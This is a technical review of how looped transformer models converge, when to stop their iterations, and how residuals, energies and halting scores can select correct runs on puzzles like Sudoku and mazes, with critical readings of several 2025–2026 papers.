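*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that convergence at a spectral radius of exactly 1 is slower than exponential, if it happens at all. The toy map with a = 1 converges this slowly to its fixed point, zero. At z = 0.1 the residual is 0.001, only 1 percent of the state, but z takes nearly 5,000 more updates to reach 0.01.

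### Two stopping rules on the same run

Suppose that a one-dimensional state starts at 0 and takes these steps:

| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Change in step | – | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

A rule that requires a step below 0.05 stops after update 7, with the state at 1.05. A rule that requires two successive changes in the step to be below 0.02 stops after update 5, with the state at 0.91, because the second difference is zero when the state drifts at a constant rate. If the decoder switches answers at z = 1, the two rules return different answers.

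If the state instead alternates between steps of 0.04 and −0.04, the first rule stops the loop at once, but the second never does because the step changes by 0.08 every time.

Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) proposed the second rule for language models in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style model with separate loops around layer 4, layers 5–6, and layer 7. Within each loop, the steps shrank quickly, typically over 5 to 10 updates. The average cosine between successive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65 late in training.

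Pappone and colleagues describe these steps as increasingly orthogonal, but such cosines correspond to angles of 50 to 60 degrees. In the model's 768-dimensional state space, two random directions usually have a cosine within 0.04 of zero, so successive steps are still strongly aligned. The average also doesn't show that a typical token follows a spiral, because half the tokens could be moving straight ahead while the other half turn sharply.

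In tests by Pappone and colleagues, loosening the second-difference threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds, with almost no loss in prediction quality. The KL rule also preserved quality but was slower. The step-size rule reduced quality at thresholds above 0.001, and sharply at 0.01. They suggest that rotation makes the step-size rule unreliable, because step size can level off while the direction keeps changing.

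Geometry only partly supports this explanation. For two steps of equal length s at an angle θ, the second difference is 2s sin(θ/2). At 60 degrees this equals s, so a state circling at this rate keeps both measurements constant. If each step is half the length of the last and turns by 60 degrees, the second difference is 1.7 times the latest step. The second-difference rule then stops later at the same threshold, and requiring two successive hits delays it further. Some of its advantage over the step-size rule may therefore come from running more loops. Comparing the rules at the same average number of loops would control for this.

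### Tokens that settle, orbit or drift

After every loop, Geiping and colleagues measured how far each token's part of Huginn's latent state was from its position after 128 loops. The distances shrank at very different rates for different tokens. In one unsafe request, they shrank slowly on the words that made the request objectionable, and the three identical dots of an ellipsis behaved differently from one another. For some tokens, the distance rose before it fell.

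Projections onto a few principal components showed the states of many tokens converging to a point. Others orbited, including the state of the token "3" in a maths problem. A third kind kept drifting in one direction. Geiping and colleagues call these sliders and suggest that the model could use them to count its loops. A plot of the drift cannot test this, because a state can drift steadily without any later computation using its position.

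These examples show what can happen, but not how often. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) studied this more systematically and found that the vast majority of tokens reach a fixed point, while orbits and drifts are rare.

*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) finds that later tokens in Huginn can converge before earlier ones. It counts a token as converged when its relative change falls below 2 percent. The number of loops this takes has a rank correlation of only 0.14 with the token's position.

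A later token attends to earlier ones, so its state may change again if theirs do. The spectral radius does not reflect this influence. Buehlmaier proves that when tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, the eigenvalues of J are just those of each token's response to its own state. The influence between tokens can still temporarily amplify a disturbance, as the off-diagonal 5 does in the two-by-two matrix.

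Tokens settle at different times, which suggests stopping the loop separately for each one. Geiping and colleagues stop when the KL divergence between successive predictions falls below 0.0005, slightly less than the divergence for the shift from 90 to 89 percent in the example above. They tested this on 50 questions from each of several subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, posing the questions as open conversation. The model took on average 3.5 more loops per token on moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. Early stopping lowered its score on a conversation benchmark only from 5.63 to 5.56, and changed its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by about one percentage point.

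So the rule saves computation in this model without much harm. It could still stop a run whose prediction is steady only because the relevant information hasn't reached the output position yet. One of Buehlmaier's small models must copy a symbol from the start of a sequence to the end, and information can move only one position per loop. With six positions in between, the symbol reaches the output position on the seventh loop, and the prediction there cannot depend on the symbol before then, even if it is stable.

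### One fixed point per layer

When a loop contains several layers, the state can stop changing from one pass to the next and still move at every layer. For example, if the first of two layers adds 3 and the second halves the result, a state of 3 becomes 6 and then 3 again. The residual of the whole loop is zero, but each layer moves the state by 3.

Blayney and colleagues prove more generally that if a loop has a fixed point, then the state after each of its layers is a fixed point of the same loop started from that layer. They looked for this repeating cycle of states in four models, using 256 problems from GSM8K. Huginn, the 770-million-parameter Parcae and a looped conversion of Llama all approached one quickly. Their attention patterns at each layer also became nearly constant from loop to loop, which the paper proves should happen when the state converges. The fourth model, the 1.4-billion-parameter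 Ouro, kept drifting.

They measured the distance to the state after 128 loops, as Geiping and colleagues did. This distance is zero at loop 128 even if the state never settles. It falls in a straight line if the state drifts steadily, but falls steeply and then flattens if the state converges, so the shape of the curve is more informative than its endpoint.

Blayney and colleagues tested untrained 12-layer models with five random seeds to see which design choices produce convergence. Every design was unstable without the input being fed in at every loop, and adding it stabilised most of them. Ouro does not feed the input in at every loop, but its arrangement of normalisation layers was unstable even in models that did.

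They also measured the spectral radius of A, the matrix that carries the old state into the next loop, and found values between 0.24 and 0.52 in several trained models. A is only the linear part of the update, and the attention and MLP layers add a second part to J. In one dimension, if A is 0.5 and these layers contribute a slope of 0.7, the total is 1.2 and the fixed point is unstable. If A is 1.1 and they contribute −0.3, the total is 0.8 and the fixed point is stable. Blayney and colleagues call a spectral radius of A below 1 a necessary condition for convergence, but that holds only if the nonlinear part is dropped. Buehlmaier points out that the condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for local stability of the full update.

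A is still informative about training. *Parcae* (2026) reports that training runs that diverged had learned an A with a spectral radius of 1 or more, while successful runs stayed below 1. Blayney and colleagues set A themselves in 140-million-parameter models trained with at most 16 loops. With A fixed at 0.25 times the identity, the model's predictions remained consistent up to 128 loops. With A equal to the identity, the state kept growing and predictions worsened beyond the training range. Because the experimenters chose A, their results are stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, such as Huginn and Ouro, that stability affects how a model handles extra loops.

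### More loops and worse answers

Ouro's drift matters because its accuracy drops when it runs for too many loops. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, tested the 1.4-billion-parameter version on five sets of maths problems. On GSM8K it scored 76.9 percent with two loops, 75.2 with four and 58.2 with eight.

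They traced the problem in a much smaller setting, a single transformer layer that learns to add four-digit numbers with four loops. The result depended mainly on where the normalisation layers sat. With normalisation inside the branches that compute each update, the main state grew with every loop and accuracy eventually collapsed. Normalising the whole state after each update kept it bounded, but it settled where the decoder gave poor answers. Penalising the distance between successive states during training, which directly encourages smaller steps, made almost no difference.

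Their own method, STARS, combines random numbers of training loops with a penalty intended to reduce the spectral radius of J. On the addition task it produced 100 percent accuracy at every number of loops they tested, and the states converged to a fixed point. On the maths problems it helped without removing the decline:

| Average accuracy over five maths benchmarks (percent) | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
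|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 64.5 | 67.4 | 55.1 |
| Ouro with ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3 | 70.5 | 53.0 |
| Ouro with STARS | 66.9 | 74.2 | 65.6 |

Part of the gain comes from the random loops, since Yang and colleagues found that each ingredient slowed the decline and the combination generally did best. Training with the penalty took about twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and too strong a penalty stopped the small model from learning addition.

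It is less clear that the penalty acts on the spectral radius. To save time, Yang and colleagues use only one step of power iteration, so their published algorithm penalises ‖Jv‖² for a random unit vector v. Averaged over all directions, this equals the squared Frobenius norm of J (the sum of its squared entries) divided by the number of dimensions. They consider the Frobenius norm too restrictive to penalise directly. For Buehlmaier's two-by-two matrix, the square root of the average is 3.6, four times the spectral radius. The improvement is therefore good evidence that training the update to magnify disturbances less helps, but not that the spectral radius is the quantity that matters.

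A very stable fixed point can also be useless for the task. Buehlmaier trained a small model on the copying task with eight loops and then ran it until it settled. Training made the fixed point more stable, lowering its spectral radius from 0.84 to about 0.72. But the model answered correctly only within a few loops of the eighth, and no longer did so once it settled, so stopping only at convergence would have made it fail. The model has only 32 dimensions and was always trained at the same depth, so it may not resemble a large model trained with varying numbers of loops.

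### Convergence as the signal to stop

Designers can avoid that failure by training the model to answer from a settled state. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) did this with FPRM, a seven-million-parameter model for puzzles and other algorithmic tasks. A run stops when the largest change in any entry of the state is less than 10 percent of the largest entry.

Some runs circled a fixed point without reaching it, so Movahedi and colleagues damped the updates:

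z(k+1) = η f(z(k); x) + (1 − η) z(k), with η between 0 and 1.

Damping changes the stability of the fixed points but not their location. In the toy map with a = 2.2, setting η = 0.5 changes the slope at the fixed point from −1.4 to −0.2, so the run that alternated forever now converges. FPRM lowers η whenever the residual has not improved for several updates.

Damping also shortens every step, so a small step no longer implies a small residual. Movahedi and colleagues avoid this error by measuring the residual before they damp the update. In training, however, a run can also end because η has become very small. Lowering η more slowly gave the model more updates and better accuracy, so the stopping point depends partly on the chosen schedule for η.

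In one of their tests, the models must compute the combined effect of a sequence of permutations of five objects. After training on sequences of 32, FPRM solved 98.1 percent of sequences of 128, and its number of updates grew smoothly with sequence length. TRM, with an extra layer suited to the task, reached 91.4 percent when it used all its loops but 65.3 percent when its halting score ended the runs. The residual was the better stopping signal here, though the two models also differ in architecture.

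The residual was less informative in a comparison of two FPRM variants. Movahedi and colleagues trained one with normalisation inside the branches and one with normalisation after each update, then ran both on Sudoku for far longer than in training. Their median residuals were similar and stayed below the stopping threshold, but the first variant's accuracy kept improving for almost twice as much computation as the second's.

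### When each step is a new token

Other studies apply the same measurements to models that do not loop on a fixed input. COCONUT and CODI let a language model produce a few latent vectors instead of written reasoning before it answers. The model uses each vector as part of its input when computing the next. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues, 2026) studied versions with 124 million parameters and six latent vectors on 8,792 problems from GSM8K.

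They estimate a Lyapunov exponent from the log of the ratio between successive step sizes. The ratio stayed below 1 for CODI but peaked sharply above 1 in the middle of the sequence for COCONUT. They conclude that CODI is a stable attractor and COCONUT is an unstable, expanding system.

Six vectors are too few to support that conclusion. In the toy map with a = 1.5, the run from 0.1 takes larger and larger steps over its first six states, so this estimate would class it as diverging even though it is approaching an attractor. The ratio also measures growth only in the direction the run moves, and a disturbance could grow in another. Each new latent vector can depend on all the earlier ones, so there is no single map from one vector to the next whose fixed points could be stable or unstable.

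The evidence on correctness is also inconsistent. In their discussion, Duraipandian and colleagues associate correct answers with shorter paths in CODI and more movement in COCONUT, but their appendix reports slightly longer paths for correct answers in both.

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026), a larger study, examined ordinary language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. It measured how much the hidden state at each layer changed from one written token to the next, gave more weight to the layers that transformed each token most, and averaged over the whole response. The resulting score, StALT, tended to be higher for correct answers in five reasoning models with 1.7 to 20 billion parameters, especially on maths.

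They judge the score by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Counting tokens and preferring shorter responses is a simple alternative:

| AUROC | StALT | Shorter response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
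| gpt-oss-20b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The score still separated correct from incorrect Qwen3-4B responses of similar length, so it reflects more than length. However, it picks out correct answers about as well as counting tokens does, and sometimes much worse.

These findings are consistent with the idea that a looped model should settle. A looped model's residual measures the difference between two states of the same token with the same input, so a large value means another loop would still change the result. Furuya and Tanimura compare states for different tokens, which usually stand for different words and stages of an argument. If those states stopped changing, the model would probably be repeating itself. FSRM, the bracket-matching model, has both kinds of change, because its state can settle over five updates and then jump when the next token arrives.

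The two measurements also cover different periods. StALT averages over a whole response, while a stopping rule uses the latest change. A run that moves far before it settles therefore has a high StALT value but a small latest change.

More movement doesn't always accompany better performance either. Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to the same problems they tested it on. Accuracy rose slightly while StALT fell steadily. They interpret the fall as a shift from reasoning towards memorised patterns, which fits the result, but they did not measure memorisation separately.

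### State size, normalisation and numerical precision

Dividing the residual by the size of the state makes models easier to compare, but it can make a growing state look settled. If each update adds the same vector of length 1 to a state that starts at zero, the state has length k after k updates and the relative residual is 1/k. This ratio falls below 2 percent after 50 loops even though the steps never shrink. Blayney and colleagues saw a similar effect in untrained models without repeated input, where the angle between successive states approached zero because the state had grown so large that each update barely changed its direction.

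The decoder's output may not reveal growth in the state, because the decoder usually begins with a normalisation layer, which gives the same output for (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30). Buehlmaier found that a model could learn an exploding state without any sign of it in the training loss, because the final normalisation removed the difference in scale. Layer normalisation also subtracts each token's average, so adding the same number to every entry changes neither the update nor the answer, though a residual computed on the raw state still includes the shift.

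Measuring the residual after normalisation has the opposite problem, because it hides growth in the state. If a state doubles in length at every loop without changing direction, its normalised version does not change and the residual is zero. Huginn and Ouro normalise the state inside the loop, which removes this growth from the computation as well as from the measurement. Comparing their residuals with those of a model that lets its state grow requires knowing where in the computation each residual was measured.

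The size of a residual also depends on how it is pooled across entries and tokens. If a state has 10,000 entries of size 1 and one of them changes by 1, the relative residual is 1 percent when it uses the ordinary length of the state, but 100 percent when it uses the largest entry, as FPRM does. Similarly, an average over tokens can be small while one token's digit is still changing.

Low numerical precision can make the residual exactly zero before the state has converged. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. If an entry of the state equals 1 and each update should add 0.003, the computer rounds the result back to 1 every time. The entry appears to have reached a fixed point, but at higher precision it would keep rising.

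Buehlmaier used 64-bit arithmetic to check eigenvalues and accepted a fixed point only when the relative residual was below one billionth. At each of five settings, one or two of ten untrained models did not settle within 20,000 loops, and their relative residuals remained between 0.0001 and 0.1. A looser tolerance of 2 percent, like the one for Huginn's tokens, would count some of these models as converged while they were still orbiting.

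## Selection tests: do low values go with correct answers?

A residual can fall to one billionth while the state decodes to a wrong answer. To test whether low values go with correct answers, researchers run one model many times on the same puzzle, from different random starting states or with a little noise in each update. They keep the answer from the run with the lowest value and count how often that answer is correct.

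### What to compare the chosen run with

The accuracy of a single run is the baseline. A majority vote takes the most common answer across the same runs, without using a scalar. If the model has a halting score, researchers can choose the run where that score is highest, which tests a scalar trained using correct answers. The oracle counts a puzzle as solved if any of its runs is correct. It requires the solution, so it can't be used in practice, but it sets an upper limit on the accuracy of any method that chooses among those runs.

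Selection depends only on how the scalar ranks runs of the same puzzle, so the choice of scale doesn't matter, although it affects the shape of energy traces. Every run also has the same input, so differences in E can come only from the states, unlike in the bracket traces.

Selecting from a large pool also tests a scalar's extremes, which averages can hide. Suppose that 30 percent of the runs on a puzzle are correct with energy −10, 69 percent are wrong with energy −8, and 1 percent are wrong with energy −11. On average, correct runs have clearly lower energy. The lowest-energy run in a pool of 10 is correct 88 percent of the time, but in a pool of 100 it is correct only 37 percent of the time, because the larger pool usually contains at least one of the rare wrong runs with energy −11.

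### Three kinds of correlation

A plot of a scalar against accuracy can mix three different comparisons.

When a correlation between a scalar and correctness is measured across puzzles, difficulty can affect both. Suppose that every run on an easy puzzle is correct with a residual of 0.01, and every run on a hard puzzle is wrong with a residual of 0.1. The correlation is perfect, but choosing the run with the lowest residual for each puzzle never changes whether the answer is correct. The residual could still help a user decide which answers to trust.

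If the plot compares steps, residuals and accuracy may correlate only because both change over time. Accuracy usually rises over the early updates while residuals fall. The number of completed updates would also correlate with accuracy, even though it is the same for a run that succeeds and a run that fails.

A selection test compares runs of one puzzle after the same number of updates. Difficulty and time are then equal across runs, so if a scalar separates right answers from wrong ones, it must reflect something about the individual run.

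### AKOrN on Sudoku

Miyato and colleagues trained AKOrN on 9,000 boards with 16 updates per board. The vectors for given digits start aligned with their inputs, and those for blank cells start in random directions, so the same board can be run many times from different starting points.

AKOrN's energy E levels off on familiar boards but keeps falling on harder ones, and its accuracy on the harder boards rises from 17 percent after 16 updates to 52 percent after 128. The first result compares different puzzles and the second compares different numbers of updates, so neither shows that low energy indicates a correct answer. A looped attention layer without oscillators, for which E isn't defined, also improved with extra updates, from 14 to 34 percent.

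Miyato and colleagues then chose the run with the lowest energy on each board. They also tried summing the energy over all of a run's updates, and repeated the test with a model that had no rotation term.

| Percentage of harder boards solved | With rotation | Without rotation |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 128 updates | 51.7 | 49.6 |
| Lowest final energy among 100 runs | 74.0 | 46.8 |
| Lowest summed energy among 100 runs | 81.6 | – |
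| Lowest summed energy, largest test | 89.5 | – |

The main text describes the largest test as 4,096 starts with 128 updates each, while the appendix gives 1,000 starts with 512 updates each. Either way, the test took about half a million updates per board.

Averaging the runs' predictions did not improve the answers. Miyato and colleagues call this majority voting, but averaging cell by cell can combine parts of several boards into one that no run produced. A vote between complete boards might have done better. Still, the gain of 22 points from final energy alone is good evidence that E distinguishes correct runs from wrong ones on the same board. Histograms for individual boards support this, with correct runs concentrated at low energies.

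Without rotation, the gain from selection disappears. The drop from 49.6 to 46.8 percent is small compared with the variation between trained models, so it doesn't show that selection did harm. Miyato and colleagues suggest that rotation stops the oscillators from getting stuck in bad minima. Single-run accuracy is nearly the same in both models, so rotation seems mainly to change the final energies of wrong runs.

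E was useful for selection only in the model that kept the rotation term. Rotation is one of the terms that can make E rise, so dropping it brings the model closer to the conditions of the Kuramoto proof. The result therefore separates whether E falls as the model iterates from whether low E goes with correct answers, although calling E an "energy" tends to suggest both.

The test doesn't show how many boards had at least one correct run, so the unsolved 10.5 percent could be boards where no run was correct or boards where a wrong run had the lowest energy. It also doesn't compare E with any other scalar. If most wrong runs are still moving, choosing the run with the lowest residual might have worked just as well.

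### Residuals in Equilibrium Reasoners

Huang and colleagues run the same kind of test with the residual. Their Equilibrium Reasoner is a version of TRM that they train from random starting states and with a little noise. They first plot accuracy against residual for runs of up to 1,024 rounds, and lower residuals go with higher accuracy. Each point summarises the whole test set after a given number of rounds, so this is a correlation across steps.

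A second pair of plots varies the number of rounds and the number of restarts together. Restarts begin to help only after about four rounds, when both the residual and the error fall as restarts increase. The lowest residual among 128 restarts cannot be higher than the lowest among the first eight of them, so the residual would tend to fall with more restarts even if it were unrelated to correctness.

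| Rounds | Restarts | Sudoku-Extreme (percent) | Maze-Unique (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 86.4 | 82.2 |
| 64 | 1 | 93.0 | 88.9 |
| 64 | 128 | 99.8 | 93.0 |

Extra computation can also go into a longer single run instead of restarts. On Sudoku-Lite, a random sample of 2,048 test puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a single run of 1,024 rounds solved 96.1 percent. Using 128 restarts of 64 rounds each, which takes eight times as much computation, solved 97.9 percent. That leaves 43 puzzles unsolved, whereas the full set's accuracy of 99.8 percent would leave about four. The difference is too large for chance, so some setting probably differed between the two tests.

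For each puzzle, Huang and colleagues choose the restart with the lowest average residual over the last three rounds and compare it with a majority vote. On TRM with its usual training, this method could do worse than the vote. On the Equilibrium Reasoner, it did as well or better with the same number of restarts.

The result depends on training, as a simple example shows. Suppose each update multiplies distances by 0.8 near a correct fixed point and by 0.5 near a spurious one. After 20 updates, a distance of 1 has shrunk to 0.012 near the correct point and to 0.000001 near the spurious one. Choosing the candidate with the lowest residual then gives the wrong answer whenever the pool contains both. This rule favours attractors with faster convergence, so it works only if training has made convergence faster at the correct attractors or has left few spurious ones.

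### Four landscapes

Huang and colleagues sort puzzles by the attractors that a model has for them. They ran 512 random starts over 256 Sudoku puzzles, projected the paths into two dimensions and coloured them by whether the answer was right. They describe four types of landscape and what extra computation should do in each. The last column of the table adds what each type implies for selection.

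| Landscape | More rounds | More restarts | Run with the lowest residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correct attractor | No help | No help | Wrong |
| Correct and spurious attractors | Help runs already in the correct basin | Help most | Right or wrong, depending on which attractor pulls harder |
| One correct attractor with a small or weak basin | Help runs settle once they enter it | Help runs find it | Usually right if the other runs are still moving |
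| One broad, stable correct attractor | Help | Add little | Right |

A residual can improve most on a vote in the third type. If 5 of 100 runs reach the correct answer and 10 unsettled runs happen to agree on a wrong one, the vote selects the wrong answer and the residual selects the correct one. Spurious attractors can reverse this advantage. If 70 of 100 runs reach the correct answer but one settles faster on a wrong one, the residual selects that wrong answer even though a vote would have been correct.

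The four types are useful for thinking about failures, but Huang and colleagues do not report how many puzzles belong to each. Without those counts, nobody can use the classification to predict how often a low residual will accompany a wrong answer.

### An energy that checks the rules

The highest selection scores come from a different kind of scalar. *Energy-Guided Recursive Model* (Zhao and Tang, 2026) builds an energy from the rules of each puzzle and uses it to choose among runs of an already trained Equilibrium Reasoner.

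For Sudoku, the energy uses the probabilities that the decoder gives to each digit in each cell. In every row, column and 3-by-3 box, it adds up the probabilities of all the arrangements that contain each digit once and agree with the given digits. It takes minus the logarithm of each total and sums the results:

E = −Σⱼ τ log Σₘ exp( (1/τ) Σᵢ L[i, mᵢ] )

Here j runs over the rows, columns and boxes, m over the legal arrangements of each, and i over its cells. L[i, d] is the log-probability of digit d in cell i, and τ is a temperature. The form comes from the memory energy of Ramsauer and colleagues, with legal arrangements in place of stored patterns.

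When τ is 1, the inner sum is the chance of drawing a legal row if each cell's digit is drawn independently from the network's probabilities. For example, a row might have two cells and the digits 1 and 2. If the network gives 90 percent to 1 in the first cell and 90 percent to 2 in the second, the chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the energy is 0.20. If it gives 90 percent to 1 in both cells, the chance is 0.18 and the energy is 1.71.

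For mazes, the energy scores the decoded route. It checks that the start and goal each have one neighbour on the route, that every other cell on the route has two, and that the route is connected and free of loops. The latent state z appears in neither formula, so one could apply the maze energy to a route drawn by hand. It is therefore a verifier, and its success is not evidence about what happens inside the network.

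Zhao and Tang used five types of pencil puzzle from the PPBench collection. They ran each puzzle 128 times, with 64 rounds per run, and applied every selection method to the same runs. Confidence here means the average probability the network gives to its chosen symbols.

| Percentage solved | Sudoku-Lite | PPBench | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 89.31 | 68.44 | 89.10 |
| Majority vote | 97.90 | 79.07 | 97.80 |
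| Highest halting score | 98.54 | 83.39 | 97.30 |
| Highest confidence | 98.58 | 80.73 | 97.80 |
| Lowest rule energy | 98.83 | 88.04 | 99.30 |
| Oracle | 98.83 | 88.04 | 99.30 |

The rule energy matches the oracle on all three tasks, as a good verifier should. In a Sudoku with a unique solution, only one complete board obeys the rules and matches the clues. Each maze in Maze-Unique has only one route from start to goal that does not double back. Zhao and Tang acknowledge that their tests do not separate the contribution of the Hopfield-style terms from that of a plain rule checker.

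The table is more informative about the other methods. On Sudoku, the halting score recovers 97 percent of the gap between a single run and the oracle, and the majority vote recovers 90 percent. On PPBench, the figures are 76 and 54 percent. On mazes, the vote does slightly better than the halting score. Each comparison is between runs of the same puzzle, so the halting score clearly reflects something about the individual run, but how much depends on the task.

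The comparison does not include the residual, although the designers of the model that produced the runs present it as a reliable way to choose among them. Zhao and Tang also say that the earlier results with 128 restarts were selected by majority vote, whereas Huang and colleagues credit selection by convergence. It is therefore unclear how much the residual contributed to the 99.8 percent result on Sudoku.

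### Halting scores that stop discriminating

Zhao and Tang also plot the best halting score, confidence and rule energy in each pool of maze runs as the number of rounds grows from 1 to 64. The halting score and confidence level off within a few rounds, while accuracy is still changing. The rule energy keeps falling over most of the range. This correlation across rounds doesn't show how well each scalar ranks runs, but they also ran the selection test after 16 rounds.

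| Percentage of mazes solved | 16 rounds | 64 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 81.4 | 89.1 |
| Highest halting score | 99.4 | 97.3 |
| Highest confidence | 99.4 | 97.8 |
| Lowest rule energy | 99.9 | 99.3 |
| Oracle | 99.9 | 99.3 |

Going from 16 to 64 rounds improves the average run but makes the selected run worse. Selecting by halting score solves 21 fewer mazes. Part of this loss arises because six more mazes have no correct run to select, but the score also becomes worse at picking out correct runs where they exist. This is possibly because wrong runs after 16 rounds are often unfinished and have low halting scores, while wrong runs after 64 rounds may have settled and have scores as high as correct ones. The two pools come from separate sets of runs, so a difference of a few mazes could be chance.

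For the same reason, rule energy can help decide when to stop a run. In another test, Zhao and Tang stopped each batch of mazes when its average rule energy had almost levelled off. The runs took 7.6 rounds on average and solved 99.6 percent of the mazes. Runs in that test could also exchange states during the computation, so the result is not due to the stopping rule alone.

### Energies from inside a model

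Two smaller tests by Zhao and Tang use energies that the model itself computes, so these tests are more relevant to energy-like scalars than the main results.

In the first test, Zhao and Tang trained an Equilibrium Reasoner whose layers follow the Energy Transformer, a design that derives attention from an energy, and ran it 16 times on each puzzle in Sudoku-Lite. A single run solved 66.0 percent of the puzzles, and a majority vote solved 65.3 percent. Choosing the run with the lowest Energy Transformer energy solved 76.9 percent, or 1,574 puzzles, and choosing the most confident run solved the same number. The energy separates right from wrong runs of the same puzzle, but confidence, which can be computed from any model's output probabilities, did equally well. Zhao and Tang report no oracle result for this test.

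The second test, by Zhao and Tang, is on language. It uses an Energy-Based Transformer with 45 million parameters, which refines each candidate prediction by moving downhill on a learned energy. They produced eight candidate trajectories for each of 33,000 documents and measured perplexity. A perplexity of 44 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were guessing among 44 equally likely tokens.

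| Method | Perplexity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 44.189 | – |
| Average of the eight candidates | 44.147 | 0.094% |
| Candidate with the lowest learned energy | 44.180 | 0.020% |
| Memory-based energy | 43.419 | 1.742% |

The learned energy hardly helps, but the comparison with the memory-based energy is uneven. The memory stores which tokens followed similar short contexts in the training text and earlier in the same document. The method blends these frequencies into the model's predictions, so it adds information that none of the eight candidates had and doesn't choose among them. Averaging the candidates also changes perplexity by only about a tenth of a percent, which suggests that they are very similar and that even a perfect ranking might help very little.

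### Predicting whether selection will help

Selection tests can't be scored without the correct answers, so a user who lacks them cannot run one. Corbett, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning*, looked for signs in the runs themselves. They ran trained TRMs on 16 copies of each puzzle for 48 steps, adding noise to each inner update. They used the halting score to weight each copy, and their method could replace low-weight copies with duplicates of higher-weight ones.

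Their first diagnostic is local stability. Suppose that, near the noiseless path, each update multiplies distances by at most ρ, with ρ below 1. Then, while a noisy run stays near that path, its expected squared deviation is at most

σ²ν² / (1 − ρ²),

where σ²ν² bounds the expected squared size of the noise in one update. With ρ = 0.5, the noise never builds up to more than 1.33 times the value for a single update. In both Sudoku and Maze-Hard, the measured deviations respected the bound at moderate noise levels. This means that noise produces variations on the original run without derailing it. It gives no information about which variation is correct.

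The second diagnostic concerns the halting score, which Corbett and colleagues call the guide. Let q be the logarithm of the halting probability, and multiply each run's weight by e^(βq), where β sets how strongly the guide counts. Let p(β) be the total weight on correct runs. Its rate of change as β grows is the covariance between q and correctness. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no quantity is at most ½, so

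|p(β) − p(0)| ≤ (β/2) × (largest standard deviation of q across the runs).

Computing the right-hand side of the bound doesn't require the solution. On Maze-Hard, the standard deviation was at most 0.04, so with β = 1 the guide could move at most 2 percent of the weight. On Sudoku, the bound allowed at least 12.5 percent even with β = 0.25. Corbett and colleagues concluded that guidance would fail on Maze-Hard, and they had chosen the guidance settings without using any Maze-Hard data. They call all their diagnostics label-free in the conference abstract but are more careful in the longer version, because measuring whether correct runs have higher scores requires labels.

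The selection results match the prediction:

| Percentage solved | Sudoku-Extreme | Sudoku puzzles that a noiseless run fails | Maze-Hard | PPBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless run | 85.9 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 62.5 |
| One noisy run | 84.3 | 35.7 | 85.2 | 63.6 |
| Majority vote | 96.8 | 79.5 | 86.0 | 67.7 |
| Highest final halting score | 98.1 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 79.5 |
| Oracle | 98.1 | 88.4 | 91.3 | 82.8 |

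The more elaborate method with weights and duplicates solved 98.0, 85.9, 85.6 and 77.9 percent, no better than taking the run with the highest final score. The second column of the table is the most convincing evidence that the score does much more on Sudoku than identify easy puzzles. It leaves out the puzzles that a noiseless run already solves, and selecting by halting score still finds a correct run whenever there is one.

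The bound's successful prediction is weaker evidence than it seems. The bound limits how much weight moves, but the method returns the answer of the single run with the highest weight. If the correct run out of 16 has q = −0.010 and all the others have −0.011, then with β = 1 the guide can move only about a hundredth of a percentage point of the weight, but the correct run still has the highest weight. The scores can therefore have a small spread and still rank the correct run first. The evidence that they ranked runs poorly on Maze-Hard comes from the labelled results, where choosing the run with the highest score gained less than two points over a noisy run, while the oracle gained six.

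The mazes may explain the poor ranking. Maze-Hard accepts only one route even where several are equally short, so the halting score had to learn a distinction that the maze doesn't contain. In Zhao and Tang's tests on mazes with a single shortest route, the halting score closed 80 percent of the gap to the oracle. The models and training also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. Corbett and colleagues propose another explanation, that small errors in a route matter too much for this kind of training to work well.

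They also added large random errors to every halting score. Choosing by the final score then solved 65.3 percent of the puzzles that a noiseless run fails, down from 88.4 percent without the errors. Choosing by the sum of the scores over all 48 steps still solved 83.9 percent, because the errors largely cancel in the sum. The same effect may help explain why summed energy beat final energy in AKOrN, where E fluctuates from one update to the next. But runs that reach low energy early also tend to have lower sums, and the AKOrN test cannot separate the two effects.

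### Disagreement between runs

The third diagnostic, which needs no halting score, is the entropy of the 16 runs' answers in each cell. Corbett and colleagues use it to measure how widely the answers spread over the possible digits, with zero meaning that all the runs agree. On Sudoku, a randomly chosen wrong cell had higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one 83 percent of the time. Among puzzles that a noiseless run fails, the figure was 71 percent. The drop suggests that part of the signal comes from difficulty, which varies less among these puzzles.

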